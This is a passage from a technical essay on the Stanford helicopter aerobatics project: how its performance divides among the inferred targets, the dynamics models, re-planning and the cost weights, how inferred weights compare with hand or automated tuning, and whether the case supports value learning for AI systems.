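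Re-planning during the flight is a serious alternative explanation for the performance. Abbeel and colleagues wrote in 2010 that tic-tocs and the chaos manoeuvre gained more from extra rounds of optimisation during the flight than from planning further ahead. But they also describe a test that suggests re-planning was less important. In winds below 5 miles per hour, they repeatedly flew their second airshow with planning horizons of two seconds, one second and zero. With a horizon of zero, the computer applies the gains it computed before take-off instead of re-planning.

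The helicopter completed the airshow every time, including an ordinary tic-toc, a sideways tic-toc, and in-place flips and rolls. So none of these manoeuvres needs re-planning when the air is calm and the target and model are good. The target and the local models are therefore the likelier reasons for the tic-toc's success.

The group did find that shorter horizons led to a significantly higher total cost, though they gave no figures. Cost is a reasonable measure here because the test varied the horizon and presumably kept the weights the same. In stronger winds of around 20 miles per hour, re-planning let the helicopter complete manoeuvres it could not otherwise have finished. Re-planning corrects large deviations, for which gains computed around the target path are no longer suitable. In the group's simulator, the helicopter typically got about 80% of the way back to its path within two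 seconds and nearly all the way within five, but the computer was too slow for a five-second horizon.

The weights could also have differed between the failed tic-tocs and the successful one. The group says it tried the hand-written target extensively, and someone probably adjusted the weights during those attempts. If so, none of the weights they tried could make up for the poor target. But the papers don't report what changed between attempts.

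### The airshow before and after a model update

The cleanest comparison comes from the first airshow. On its first autonomous run, the helicopter had a root-mean-square position error of 3.29 metres. After the group added data from autonomous flights to the dynamics model and computed a new controller, the error fell to 1.75 metres, a 72% reduction in mean squared error.

The group's written procedure for these updates keeps the same reward function, so the weights should not have changed. The target should also have stayed the same, because re-estimating it took several minutes. Adding flight data and computing a new controller took only seconds, so the group could make several test flights on one tank of fuel, which lasted about eight minutes. If they followed this procedure, the improvement came from the better model, apart from any effect of a change in the wind. They did not report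 the wind on these flights or how many updates they made.

This result measures how much a better model improved performance with one particular set of weights. The improvement could have been larger or smaller with a different set, so even this result doesn't show how much of the performance came from the weights.

Suppose the helicopter in the one-variable example experiences a steady push of 1 per step, as large as a typical gust, and the model leaves it out. Once the engineers add the push to the model, the controller cancels it with a constant input, and the cost penalizes only departures from that input. The table gives the root-mean-square error.

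| | Equal weights | Error weight ten times the effort weight |
|---|---|---|
| Push missing from the model | 1.95 | 1.48 |
| Push included in the model | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Starting from the top left corner, changing the weights first reduces the error by 24%, but changing them after correcting the model reduces it by only 7%. Even in a system this simple, the weights' share of the improvement has no single value, because it depends on how good everything else already is. This fits the group's remark in 2010 that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked.

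### What happened when terms were missing from the cost

The 2006 paper by Abbeel and colleagues gives the better evidence that the cost function mattered, because it describes flights with and without particular terms.

Without a penalty on changes in the inputs, the controllers were unstable on the real helicopter and tended to switch the inputs rapidly between low and high values. An ordinary penalty on squared inputs does little to discourage this, because it is the same for an input that alternates between +1 and −1 as for one that stays at +1. A penalty on squared changes adds nothing for the steady input, but adds 4 times the term's weight at every step for the alternating one.

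When the cost for the funnels left out the running total of past heading errors, the controllers often failed entirely, and the group saw heading errors of 20 to 40 degrees, compared with a root-mean-square error of 15 degrees when the total was included. The controllers failed because heading errors compounded. The computer calculates its gains from a linear approximation that is accurate near the target orientation. As the heading drifts, the approximation gets worse, so the inputs become less suitable and the heading drifts further. If the nose is 30 degrees off, a force meant to point at the centre of the circle has a sideways component half its size. The running total mattered less for flips and rolls.

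Delay may partly explain why the controllers often became unstable when the group put more weight on accumulated position error. The next table shows the effect in the one-variable example, with equal weights on error and effort, a running total of error that fades by 1% per step, and the steady push of 1 that the model leaves out. All four controllers are stable in the model used to design them.

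| Weight on the squared running total | Gain on the error | Gain on the running total | Lasting offset caused by the push | Behaviour if measurements arrive one step late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 1.62 | stable |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.17 | stable |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.06 | stable |
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.41 | – | unstable |

Adding the term with a weight of 0.01 removes about nine tenths of the offset, and a weight of 0.1 removes most of the rest. Above about 0.16, the delayed measurements make the controller unstable. A designer can therefore choose from a broad range of good weights, but the range ends abruptly, and the design model does not show where.

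### Adding a term and setting its weight

These results show that the reward function was critical, but most of them aren't evidence for inverse reinforcement learning, because they concern which terms the cost contained, and the engineers chose those terms. Abbeel and colleagues compare the penalty on input changes to frequency shaping, an established technique for making LQR controllers less jerky. They compare the running totals to the integral term of a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry. They don't mention the pilot's flight as a reason for adding either one.

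The 2004 algorithm couldn't have added features such as the penalty on input changes, because it only assigns weights to features that someone has already listed. If that penalty had been missing from the list, the algorithm would have searched for the best imitation of the pilot without it. The engineers might then have noticed that the controller's inputs were much jerkier than the pilot's, but they would still have had to think of adding the penalty themselves.

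The flip is the only reported case in which a better weight on an existing term improved the flying. The group stopped an oscillation by raising the penalty on input changes, and the pilot's demonstration deserves some of the credit for that change. But the group reported no measurements of the oscillation before or after it, and the hour of tuning in the simulator had already produced most of that controller's weights.

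The other reports about weights, on accumulated position error and on the algorithm's inferred weights, describe failures. They give good reasons to avoid bad weights, but they don't show how much better the best weights are than adequate ones, and a case for inferring weights would need that comparison.

### Dividing the credit

| Component | Published evidence | Confounds and gaps |
|---|---|---|
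| Target inferred from demonstrations | Scatter in rolls fell from 4.6 to 2.3 m; the tic-toc succeeded on the first attempt after repeated failures | Local models and re-planning were also new; the pilot had changed, and possibly the sensors and weights |
| Dynamics model refitted to flight data | Airshow error fell from 3.29 to 1.75 m | Wind and number of updates not given |
| Re-planning in flight | Cost fell with longer horizons; some manoeuvres in strong wind were impossible without it | The airshow also succeeded without it in calm air; no cost figures |
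| Penalty on input changes | Controllers were unstable without it; a higher weight led to the final flip controller | No measurements; engineers added the term and set its weight |
| Running total of heading error | Heading errors of 20 to 40 degrees without it, 15 degrees with it | Figures only for funnels; the first is a range and the second an average |
| Running total of position error | No benefit; controllers often unstable at higher weights | Weights not given |
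| Weights inferred from the pilot's flight | Often unsafe to fly | No comparison with hand-set weights |

The evidence for a measured improvement is strongest for the refitted model. The inferred target probably contributed much to the performance of the rolls and the tic-toc, although the group never tested it separately from the local models. Bad weights can ruin a flight, and the group had to find weights that didn't, but none of these comparisons shows that inferring the weights made the helicopter fly better.

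## When does inferring weights beat tuning them by hand or by trial?

The helicopter papers don't compare inferred weights with the alternatives, but work on other robots and vehicles provides some evidence. Engineers have three main ways to set quadratic weights, each with a different source for the trade-off between errors.

| Method | Source of the trade-off | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
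| Hand tuning | An engineer's idea of acceptable errors, revised after each test | Someone who knows which weight causes which fault |
| Tuning by trial | A written score for the whole flight | Tens to hundreds of flights, real or simulated |
| Inference | An expert's recorded flights | A list of features, a dynamics model and a target trajectory |

### Starting from acceptable errors

Hand tuning often begins with *Bryson's rule*, which Hespanha, in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*, calls simple and reasonable. The designer decides on the largest acceptable value of each error and input, then sets

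weight = 1 / (largest acceptable value)²

Each term in the cost then equals 1 when the quantity it penalizes reaches its limit. For example, a designer might take the errors of the 2006 tail-in funnel as limits and aim to use no more than a fifth of the available control input.

| Quantity | Largest acceptable value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 1.5 m | 0.44 |
| Heading error | 15 degrees (0.262 rad) | 14.6 |
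| Control input | 0.2 of full range | 25 |

The rule adjusts the weight to the units. If the designer measures heading in degrees, the weight becomes 0.0044 and the controller stays the same. The rule also lets an engineer answer a manageable question instead of the nearly unanswerable one of how many square metres should count as much as a squared radian.

However, the resulting controller doesn't enforce the limits. In the one-variable example, limits of 1 metre on the error and 0.5 on the input give weights of 1 and 4 and a gain of 0.39. If gusts typically push the aircraft half a metre at each step, the error still exceeds 1 metre about 11% of the time. The rule also doesn't account for sensor delays or other faults in the dynamics model.

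Hespanha writes that the rule usually gives good results but is often only a starting point for trial and error. Engineers still use it for aircraft. In *C-ZUPT* (2025), researchers used the rule to choose the LQR weights of a hovering quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), but warned that the aircraft operates so close to instability that slightly wrong weights can spoil its performance.

Ng had used hand-set weights on a helicopter before the aerobatics project. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues taught a 3.6-metre Yamaha helicopter to hover. They used a quadratic reward and chose the weights so that every term was roughly the same size. A learning algorithm then adjusted the controller in simulation to maximise this reward. On the real helicopter, the controller hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha.

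For competition manoeuvres, Ng and colleagues had to change more than the weights. A helicopter that follows a moving target point always lags behind it, so the hovering reward would have penalised position error even when the helicopter flew perfectly along the path. They worried that the controller would fly too aggressively to reduce this error, so they rewrote the reward to measure distance from the path instead and added a reward for progress along it. The retrained controller flew three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a model helicopter competition fairly accurately.

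Inferring the weights would not have solved this problem, because an algorithm would wrongly treat a pilot's lag behind the moving point as tolerance of position error.

### Letting test flights choose the weights

An engineer who can score a flight can leave the choice of weights to a search algorithm. *Bayesian optimisation* is a popular choice when each test is expensive:

1. Test a few settings of the weights and score each result.
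2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested setting, along with the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Test a setting that has a good predicted score or a very uncertain one.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, applied this to a robot arm balancing a pole. They let the algorithm vary two of the LQR weights and ran each test for two minutes. After 20 rounds, the average cost was 31.9% lower than with the controller they had designed from their best model of the pole.

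The score was itself a quadratic cost with hand-set weights. Marco and colleagues wanted quiet motion, so they put a weight of 100 on the pole's squared rate of rotation and 200 on the squared velocity of the robot's hand. The score stayed fixed during the search, which started with a controller designed for exactly these weights. The search ended with a controller designed for weights of 0.5 and 140, so they got the quiet motion they wanted by designing as if the pole's rotation hardly mattered.

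Marco and colleagues therefore distinguish *performance weights*, which express what the designer wants, from *design weights*, which go into the LQR calculation. With a perfect linear model the two would be the same. In the one-variable example, they differ when measurements arrive one step late and the design model omits the delay. If the performance weights on squared error and squared input are equal, using them as the design weights gives an average cost of 3.62 per step. The best controller that LQR can produce here lowers that cost to 2.82, but this requires a design weight on squared input about 4.2 times the one on squared error.

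Even perfect inference recovers at most the pilot's performance weights, but a controller built on an inaccurate model needs design weights that compensate for the inaccuracy. Trials on the real helicopter provide information about delays in the computer's sensors that a recording of the pilot doesn't contain.

### The cost of trials

Marco and colleagues also tested a pole twice as long as the one in their model. The first controller could not balance it, but within 20 rounds the search found one that could. Searching over four weights instead of two lowered the cost by another 31.7% after 46 rounds. This search kept producing unstable controllers, and each time the group stopped the arm and recorded a fixed, bad score. Testing an unstable controller is harmless with a pole but much riskier with a helicopter.

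*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization on real hardware. The vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters, whereas the 2006 helicopter cost had 23 ratios to set. The review recommends starting with four more tests than there are parameters, which would mean 27 flights before the algorithm began selecting settings. Finding 27 sufficiently varied settings that don't crash the aircraft would probably be harder than finding the flying time, which is only 36 minutes at 80 seconds per funnel.

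"Safe" versions of the method start from a setting that is known to work and test only settings the statistical model predicts are safe. Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the unknown score that are hard to check. Stenger and colleagues found that most practical applications replace the theoretical safety margin with a rule of thumb, and that one group reported safety violations caused by errors in the statistical model's own settings.

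Tuning by trial in simulation avoids the danger. In *TurboMPC* (2026), researchers used more than 256 simulated trials to tune the weights of a racing car's *model predictive controller*, which keeps re-planning over a short horizon as the later Stanford controllers did. The real car was significantly faster with these weights than with hand-tuned ones. The hand-tuned controller followed its planned inputs too closely, braking at every turn even when the car could have gone faster.

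This is a direct comparison, though it tests trial and error instead of inference. To keep the driving smooth, the researchers fixed the penalty on changes in the inputs instead of letting the algorithm set it. The Stanford group had also set this penalty by hand.

The significance of a win over hand-tuned weights also depends on how well those weights were tuned. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026), a simulation study, gives this caveat about its own baselines, which were not individually optimised. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) used a stronger baseline. It compared automatic tuning on a real quadrotor with parameters that an expert had tuned over several days, which it regarded as near-optimal when disturbances were small.

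### Calculating which way to move each weight

Bayesian optimisation treats the aircraft as a black box. Gradient methods instead calculate how a small change in each weight would change the score. A weight affects the controller's inputs, which affect the path, which affects the score, so the chain rule gives the overall effect.

In the one-variable example with a delay, raising the effort weight from 1 to 1.1 lowers the gain from 0.618 to 0.602 and the cost from 3.62 to 3.50. A gradient method would therefore keep raising the weight until it reached about 4.2. This works only if the model used to compute the gradient includes the delay. In a model without the delay, equal weights are already optimal, so the gradient is zero and the method does not change them.

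Calculating the weights can take a lot of computation. *AD-MPCC* (2026) adjusts the weights of a racing controller as it drives. For each gradient, the method has to solve the controller's planning problem once for every step of the period over which it measures performance. After each update, it also moves any weight outside its permitted range back inside, so a person still has to choose that range.

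Graphics processors have made such calculations much more practical. *CuPIQP* (2026) tuned the weights for a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, as it flew a figure of eight every four seconds. Its model has 12 states and 4 inputs, like the helicopter's. The root-mean-square position error fell from 187 to 55 millimetres, though how impressive that is depends on how good the starting weights were.

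*DiffCoTune* (2025) addresses inaccurate simulators by both tuning the controller and fitting the simulator to the target system. It uses one run on the target system per round and at most five rounds. Its score is the squared distance from the desired state, which is easy to write down if the desired state is known and the robot can reach it. The helicopter could not reach the hand-made flip targets of 2006.

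### Who writes the score?

Tuning by trial assumes that someone can say in advance how to score a flight. When requirements such as comfort are hard to put into numbers, engineers may keep adjusting the score. Stenger and colleagues write that the effort is then "only shifted from controller parameter tuning to objective function tuning".

A carelessly chosen score can also be as dangerous as a carelessly chosen weight. Stenger and colleagues give the example of minimising energy consumption without limiting the tracking error, for which the best solution is to set every gain to zero. The 2004 inverse reinforcement learning algorithm produced the same do-nothing controller in the one-variable example, but in Stenger and colleagues' example the mistake would be in the engineer's score.

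One alternative is to let a person watch two flights and choose the better one. *Preferential* Bayesian optimisation fits its statistical model to these choices instead of numerical scores. People find such comparisons easier than rating a flight on a scale, and they can judge qualities such as style that nobody has defined. But each answer gives little information. An algorithm would need 37 comparisons to choose among the 94 billion combinations in the earlier example of blind trial and error, even if each comparison ruled out half of the remaining combinations. Real comparisons are unlikely to rule out that many.

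An expert's demonstration can contain far more information than a tuning trial, because it includes a whole series of decisions. This is the main reason to infer weights, provided that the decisions reveal the expert's trade-offs.

### Inferred weights in a car park

Researchers from the helicopter project provided a good example with a car. In *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov, Ng and Thrun (2008) inferred the weights of a path planner from a few demonstrations by a human driver. The planner had to balance considerations such as keeping to the lanes and avoiding unnecessary reversing. The driver demonstrated distinct styles, and the weights inferred from each style in one car park reproduced it in another.

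This works partly because the driver constantly has to trade one thing for another. In an invented example, a driver can reach a parking space by staying in the lanes for 60 metres, or by driving 40 metres, of which 25 cut across empty bays. If he takes the short cut, 25 metres outside the lanes must bother him less than 20 metres of extra driving, so a metre outside the lanes has less than 0.8 times the weight of a metre of distance. If he stays in the lanes, the ratio is more than 0.8. A few such choices narrow the ratio down, and his reaction time has almost no effect on them.

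The test in a new car park also matters because the weights still apply there, while copying the demonstrated path would be useless. None of the styles is the correct one, so a search algorithm would have had no obvious score to optimise instead. However, reproducing a style does not show that the inferred weights outperform those a skilled engineer has tuned for the same style.

### Inferring costs from flight

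Fu's 2015 master's thesis, *Using Machine Learning to Learn from Demonstration*, is an early drone example. Fu trained one agent to fly a simulated AR.Drone, a consumer quadrotor, with a hand-written reward, and another with weights inferred by Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm. He reported that agents given demonstrations could reproduce the teacher's manoeuvre. This is evidence of successful imitation, which the 2004 guarantee covers, but not that inferred weights produce better flying than a hand-written reward.

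More recent work has often tested inference algorithms on an artificial expert. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) infers a cost for the rotation of a simulated quadrotor from a controller that is optimal for a cost the researchers chose. They can then compare controllers trained on the original cost and on the estimated one. This is a sensible check on an inference algorithm, since no one knows a human pilot's true cost. But it can't show that inference is better than hand tuning, because the researchers wrote the expert's cost by hand.

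Researchers have also inferred costs from animals. *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (2026) assumes that the birds' flight minimises a weighted sum of known terms and estimates the weights from their movements. Hand tuning and trial are hardly alternatives here, because the aim is to find out what the pigeons are doing, not to produce flocking that an engineer considers good. But the weights are meaningful only if the birds are close to optimal for some combination of the chosen terms.

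None of these three studies settles whether weights inferred from a pilot would make a real aircraft fly better than weights chosen by an engineer. The first two concern simulated drones, and the third includes no engineer's weights for comparison.

### Racing has a clock

Inferring weights is much less promising in drone racing because everyone agrees on what counts as success. In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (2025), researchers wrote an objective that rewards progress towards the next gate and uses no target trajectory. Their 340-gram quadrotor completed a real course in 6.56 seconds, compared with a theoretical optimum of 6.33. With a more conventional objective, which balances progress against staying close to a given path, it took 7.13 seconds.

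Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues also aimed directly at lap time in *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025). Their controller uses data from earlier laps to improve later ones. On a real drone, it cut lap time by 6.05% compared with the most aggressively tuned version of a leading controller.

Lap time can also guide the choice of weights. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) used it to tune two weights of a racing car's controller, one on the car's sideways distance from the path and one on how far it lagged behind. The tuning started from safe, hand-tuned values and required that no trial be slower than the first lap by more than a chosen factor.

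A human racer's preferences would add little here. If he brakes early, it may be because he reacts slowly or can't see the next gate, and a computer has no reason to copy him. Even in racing, though, Zhao and colleagues had to balance the fastest path through a gate against the risk of hitting it, and race time alone doesn't determine how much risk is worth taking.

Some aerobatic manoeuvres are easier to score than others. A funnel has a fairly natural score, because the helicopter should pass through the same points on every circuit. A flip is harder to score, because it can be smooth or jerky, tight or loose, and pilots may recognise a good one without being able to write down a formula for it.

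### Conditions that favour inference

The strongest reason to infer weights is the lack of an agreed formula for success, because an expert's choices may then be the best available description of what people want. If a formula exists, a search can optimise it directly while correcting for faults in the model.

Many conflicting terms also favour inference, but less clearly. An engineer or a Bayesian search can tune two or three weights, but 23 ratios are hard for either to tune. However, each additional ratio must also be inferred from the demonstrations, which is possible only if the expert faces situations in which the features conflict.

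Inferring weights is also more useful when the controller will face new settings. *TACO* (2025) used Bayesian optimisation to tune a simulated quadrotor's gains for four trajectories of similar shape but increasing speed. On every trajectory, the gains tuned for it performed best. Weights can adapt better because the designer can recompute the gains from them for each new task, as Jin and colleagues found when they shortened the planning horizon. But weights that compensate for one aircraft's delay may be wrong for another, so only the performance weights are worth transferring.

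Finally, the demonstrator's trade-offs have to be visible, and his limitations should not be mistaken for preferences. The car-park driver is close to ideal because he moves slowly and his path shows his choices. An aerobatic pilot is a difficult case because he reacts with a delay, his target is unknown, and he makes few errors.

The cost function for the 2006 flips had many conflicting terms, and there was no obvious way to score a flip, so it was reasonable to try inference. But the weights were hard to infer from the demonstrations, and the model was not accurate enough to make the inferred weights work on the helicopter. Inference and trial could in principle be combined. An algorithm would first infer performance weights from the pilot's flying, and a search would then look for the design weights that score best under them. In the one-variable example with a delay, inference would ideally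 find that the pilot penalizes error and effort equally, and the search would find that a controller does best by that standard when it weights effort about four times as heavily as error.

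## What does the helicopter show about learning human values?

Some writers on AI safety cite the helicopter as evidence for *value learning*, the proposal that AI systems learn what people want from sources such as people's behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends on what the Stanford algorithms inferred from the pilot, and those who cite the case give different accounts of that.

### What people say the helicopter learned

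Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 after wondering what reward flies and cockroaches maximise when they move. In his 2009 commentary in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that the helicopter's reward function specifies "what the desirable trajectories are" and "how deviations should be penalized". He thought both were implicit in the pilot's behaviour and its variability.

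That may be so, but the algorithm Russell went on to describe uses the variability only to estimate the pilot's intended flight and doesn't produce the penalties. Russell had some excuse for conflating the two, because *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, the article he was introducing, promised "reward parameters" as well as target trajectories.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) makes the boldest claim about the weights. It calls the helicopter an early and well-known application that brought the field significant attention. It says that an expert's "sophisticated preferences over 24 features were learned from recorded behavior data", and that the resulting reward function was then used to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The number 24 matches the 2006 cost function, whose weights people picked by hand. Arora and Doshi (2021) later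 published a version of the survey in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

Ten years after his commentary, Russell (2019) wrote in *Human Compatible* that the helicopter was the "most striking example of IRL [inverse reinforcement learning] in practice". This time he mentioned only the trajectory, writing that the algorithm learns what the pilot wants "in the form of trajectory constraints that it can achieve". That is a fair description of the later flights.

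Brian Christian, who wrote a book about aligning AI with human values, gave a similar account in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*. He said that even if the pilot couldn't perform a trick, the helicopter could infer what he was attempting and do it better. This slightly overstates the result, because the group typically kept the best five or so of about ten demonstrations and so relied on a pilot who could more or less do the trick.

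Other texts don't make clear what the algorithm found. Kathy Ge's lecture slides on the 2004 paper by Abbeel and Ng list helicopter flight among the hard problems that apprenticeship learning had solved. For a car in a car park and a four-legged robot, the slides describe how the algorithm learned reward weights in one place and how the researchers tested them in another. For the helicopter, they show only a general diagram labelled "Learn R", followed by the names of manoeuvres. A student could easily conclude that the algorithm had found the weights in all three cases.

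*Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, connects the helicopter with the Stanford group's loop of test flights and model updates, a method suited to machines for which random exploration is too risky. This algorithm is different from inverse reinforcement learning, but the explainer credits it to the 2004 paper on inverse reinforcement learning.

*An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter in a draft textbook, classifies the helicopter work most accurately. It puts the "stunning helicopter acrobatics" under the heading "Learning Behavior Without Generalization", together with other work on following fixed trajectories. A separate section covers inverse optimal control, the control engineers' name for inverse reinforcement learning, and uses an off-road robot as its example. But the helicopter is still loosely associated with inverse reinforcement learning, as the reference list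 of the 2026 paper on barrier functions shows.

### From the pilot to human values

These differences matter beyond the history of the helicopter because people have drawn a larger conclusion from it. In slides on value alignment, Russell offered inverse reinforcement learning as a way for a machine to learn what people value, and added "Algorithms and theorems already in place". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, went further and defined value alignment as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In the paper's game, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but the robot doesn't know at the start what that reward is.

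None of them rests the case for value learning on the helicopter alone. But in *Human Compatible* the helicopter is the practical success that Russell presents just before he turns to machines that assist people. Spelled out, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. The pilot flew according to a reward function that nobody could write down.
2. An algorithm inferred this reward function from recordings of his flights.
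3. The inferred reward function is the reason the helicopter flew so well.
4. People's behaviour reveals their values in much the same way as the pilot's flying revealed his reward function.
5. An AI system can therefore learn human values by observing people.

Russell and Christian disagree about premise 1. In 2009 Russell wrote that the reward function was "not known even to the experimenters". Christian considers the reward for a loop "pretty simple", because a couple of dozen numbers such as orientation and velocity describe the helicopter. He thinks the hard part is finding the right control inputs. Each is right about one part of the reward. The engineers listed the quantities that mattered, but they repeatedly tried and failed to write down a workable target for a tic-toc.

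Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "reward function" means. If it means only the cost weights, the premise is false for the 2006 flights, because Abbeel and colleagues found that the algorithm's weights were often unsafe to fly and chose others by hand. For the later flights, the group's accounts show at most that a comparison with the pilot guided people's choice of weights. Arora and Doshi's sentence about the 24 features is therefore wrong as written. If the reward function also includes the target trajectory, the premise is much better supported.

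Premise 3 remains unproven in either sense, because the group never tested the weights or the inferred target in isolation.

### The case for the broad reading

The mathematics favours counting the target as part of the reward. If x is the helicopter's position, x\* the target and q the weight on squared error, the cost of an error is

q(x − x\*)² = qx² − 2qx\*x + qx\*²

The last term is the same whatever the helicopter does, so it can't affect the choice of controller. The middle term is an ordinary weighted feature, with feature x and weight −2qx\*, so once q is fixed, inferring the target means inferring a weight.

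There are also many such targets. The later controllers issued 20 commands a second, so a ten-second manoeuvre has 200 time steps with 12 state values each, or 2,400 numbers in total. The 2006 cost function had about two dozen weights. By this count, the demonstrations supplied about 99% of the reward function. That exaggerates their share, because each state largely follows from the one before, but they clearly supplied something substantial that the engineers had failed to produce themselves.

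The inferred flight was also better than the demonstrations. Russell wrote in 2009 that it was much better than the expert could demonstrate, and that the helicopter eventually outperformed its teacher. Averaging explains part of the improvement. If each of five flights is a metre off at some moment, in unrelated directions, their average is typically off by about 45 centimetres. The group's algorithm did better than plain averaging because it also aligned the flights in time and checked them against the dynamics model.

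A program that only copied the pilot's stick movements would have had a much harder time. Russell mentions early work in which researchers trained a program to fly a small plane this way, and it failed whenever a disturbance took the plane into a state missing from the recordings. *An Invitation to Imitation* explains why such failures build up. If a copying program makes a mistake with probability ε in familiar situations, each mistake leads to less familiar situations, where more mistakes are likely. Over T decisions, the total can therefore grow in proportion to T²ε rather than Tε. In an 80-second funnel at ten commands a second, T is 800, so T²ε is 800 times Tε.

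The helicopter avoided this because its controller had a target and a model for working out how to return to it. This is a real advantage of learning what someone is trying to do over learning only what he did, and it is the advantage value learning is meant to provide.

One remaining objection is that the group's algorithm didn't infer the target by inverse reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because it never worked out which reward would make the pilot's stick movements optimal. Abbeel and colleagues drew this distinction themselves in 2010.

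The other objection is more important for human values. Arora and Doshi recommend learning a reward function because it transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. A target trajectory transfers to new wind conditions but not to new manoeuvres, so a tic-toc target doesn't help with a loop. The chaos manoeuvre is a partial exception, since the group built it from demonstrations of ordinary flips, though only after engineers had removed the spin from the cost. *An Invitation to Imitation* adds that other researchers have made libraries of trajectories generalise very broadly by blending them. Still, the helicopter flew routines that its pilot had already flown, while a system meant to act on people's values will constantly meet situations that nobody has demonstrated.

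### What people had to supply

Premise 4 requires human behaviour in general to be as informative as the pilot's flying. But the pilot's flying was informative partly because of what people added to it, including the list of features.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell shows what happens when such a list is wrong. His robot, Robbie, is certain that a woman called Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but she values it at 12 cents. As Robbie observes her choices, he becomes more and more certain that the value is 25 cents, the nearest one he considers possible. In another example, Robbie has a long list of Harriet's possible concerns about the climate, but it omits the colour of the sky, so he would turn the sky orange for a slightly better result on sea level and rainfall.

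The helicopter's cost function also had gaps. For the engine-off landings, it put no weight on horizontal position, which would be dangerous near a crowd, though not in an empty field. Engineers can anticipate such gaps for a helicopter. For human values, Russell recommends that the machine always allow for attributes it doesn't know about, but in 2019 he knew of no working example.

People also chose the form of the cost, and a quadratic cost can discourage a dangerous tilt but cannot rule it out. *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020) criticises reward-based methods in general for this limitation. Some behaviour, such as a collision, should never occur, but a learned reward describes only what people prefer to avoid.

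Scobee tried two ways of learning such limits. In one, he inferred them from the moments when people regarded a robot's behaviour as unsafe, which requires things to be going badly already. In the other, he inferred them from safe demonstrations by looking for constraints that would explain why people passed up rewarding behaviour, which works only if the reward is already known. The Stanford group had neither method, and people decided which weights were safe to fly.

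People also corrected the pilot's demonstrations. Suppose he drifts half a metre to the left on every flight in the averaging example, in addition to making random errors. Averaging more flights will reduce the random errors but not the drift, so the algorithm will treat the drift as part of the intended flight. The group dealt with this by asking the pilot, who said that a good flip stays in one place. The algorithm could not have learned this aim from flights that all drifted.

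Such advice was easy to use because everyone involved knew what a good flip looks like. This agreement also let the group check the inference by watching the result and noticing any wobble. Arora and Doshi prefer to measure the error of an inferred reward by how much true reward the resulting behaviour loses, and they point out that this requires knowing the true reward. For aerobatics, an expert's judgement is a decent substitute, but people who disagree about what is valuable have no comparable judge.

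The pilot was also an unusually good demonstrator. Scobee contrasts pilots, surgeons and factory workers, who spend their careers learning one kind of system in a fairly predictable environment, with hospital patients and car passengers, who may encounter a particular robot only once. He expects the burden of adapting to shift to the robot. The helicopter method was used with one of the best model-helicopter pilots available, so it hasn't been tested with people who have so little experience of the robot.

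Finally, the finished controller had no uncertainty about its objective. Russell wants machines to stay uncertain, because uncertainty gives them a reason to let people overrule them. In his example, a robot named Robbie can book a hotel whose value to Harriet is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking it at once is worth 10 on average. If Robbie asks Harriet first, there is a 40% chance that she rejects the plan, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she approves it, which is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Robbie were certain of her preferences, he would gain nothing by asking.

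The helicopter's controller minimised one fixed cost and did not represent any uncertainty about the target or the weights. Russell considers it fine for a helicopter to adopt its pilot's goals as its own. But by his own standard, the helicopter keeps the part of the old approach that he wants to replace, because its objective was treated as settled once it had been inferred.

### Aims and mistakes

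The pilot's constant drift is a small example of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases, habits and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

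They proved that the policy can't determine the pair, because for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour. The pilot from the one-variable example, who corrects half of the error at every step, illustrates this.

| What the pilot wants | How he plans | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Low error and low effort, with effort counting twice as much | Perfectly | 0.5 |
| Low error and low effort, counting equally | Always moves the stick 19% less than he should | 0.5 |
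| High error and high effort, with effort counting twice as much | Always picks the worst action by his own standards | 0.5 |
| Nothing | Follows a habit | 0.5 |

This problem differs from the ambiguity between quadratic costs that share a controller, which an observer can reduce by watching the pilot in more situations. Even knowing what he would do in every possible situation wouldn't help here, because each row of the table can be extended to cover them all.

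The third row seems absurd, but a preference for the simplest explanation cannot be relied on to rule it out. In their second result, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a very short program can convert the true pair into one of the degenerate pairs, such as a perfect planner that wants exactly what the person does, or a perfectly perverse one that wants the opposite. The degenerate pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the true one, and may well be simpler, since a full description of human biases would be long. So the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which parts of behaviour count as mistakes, and no amount of observation can supply these.

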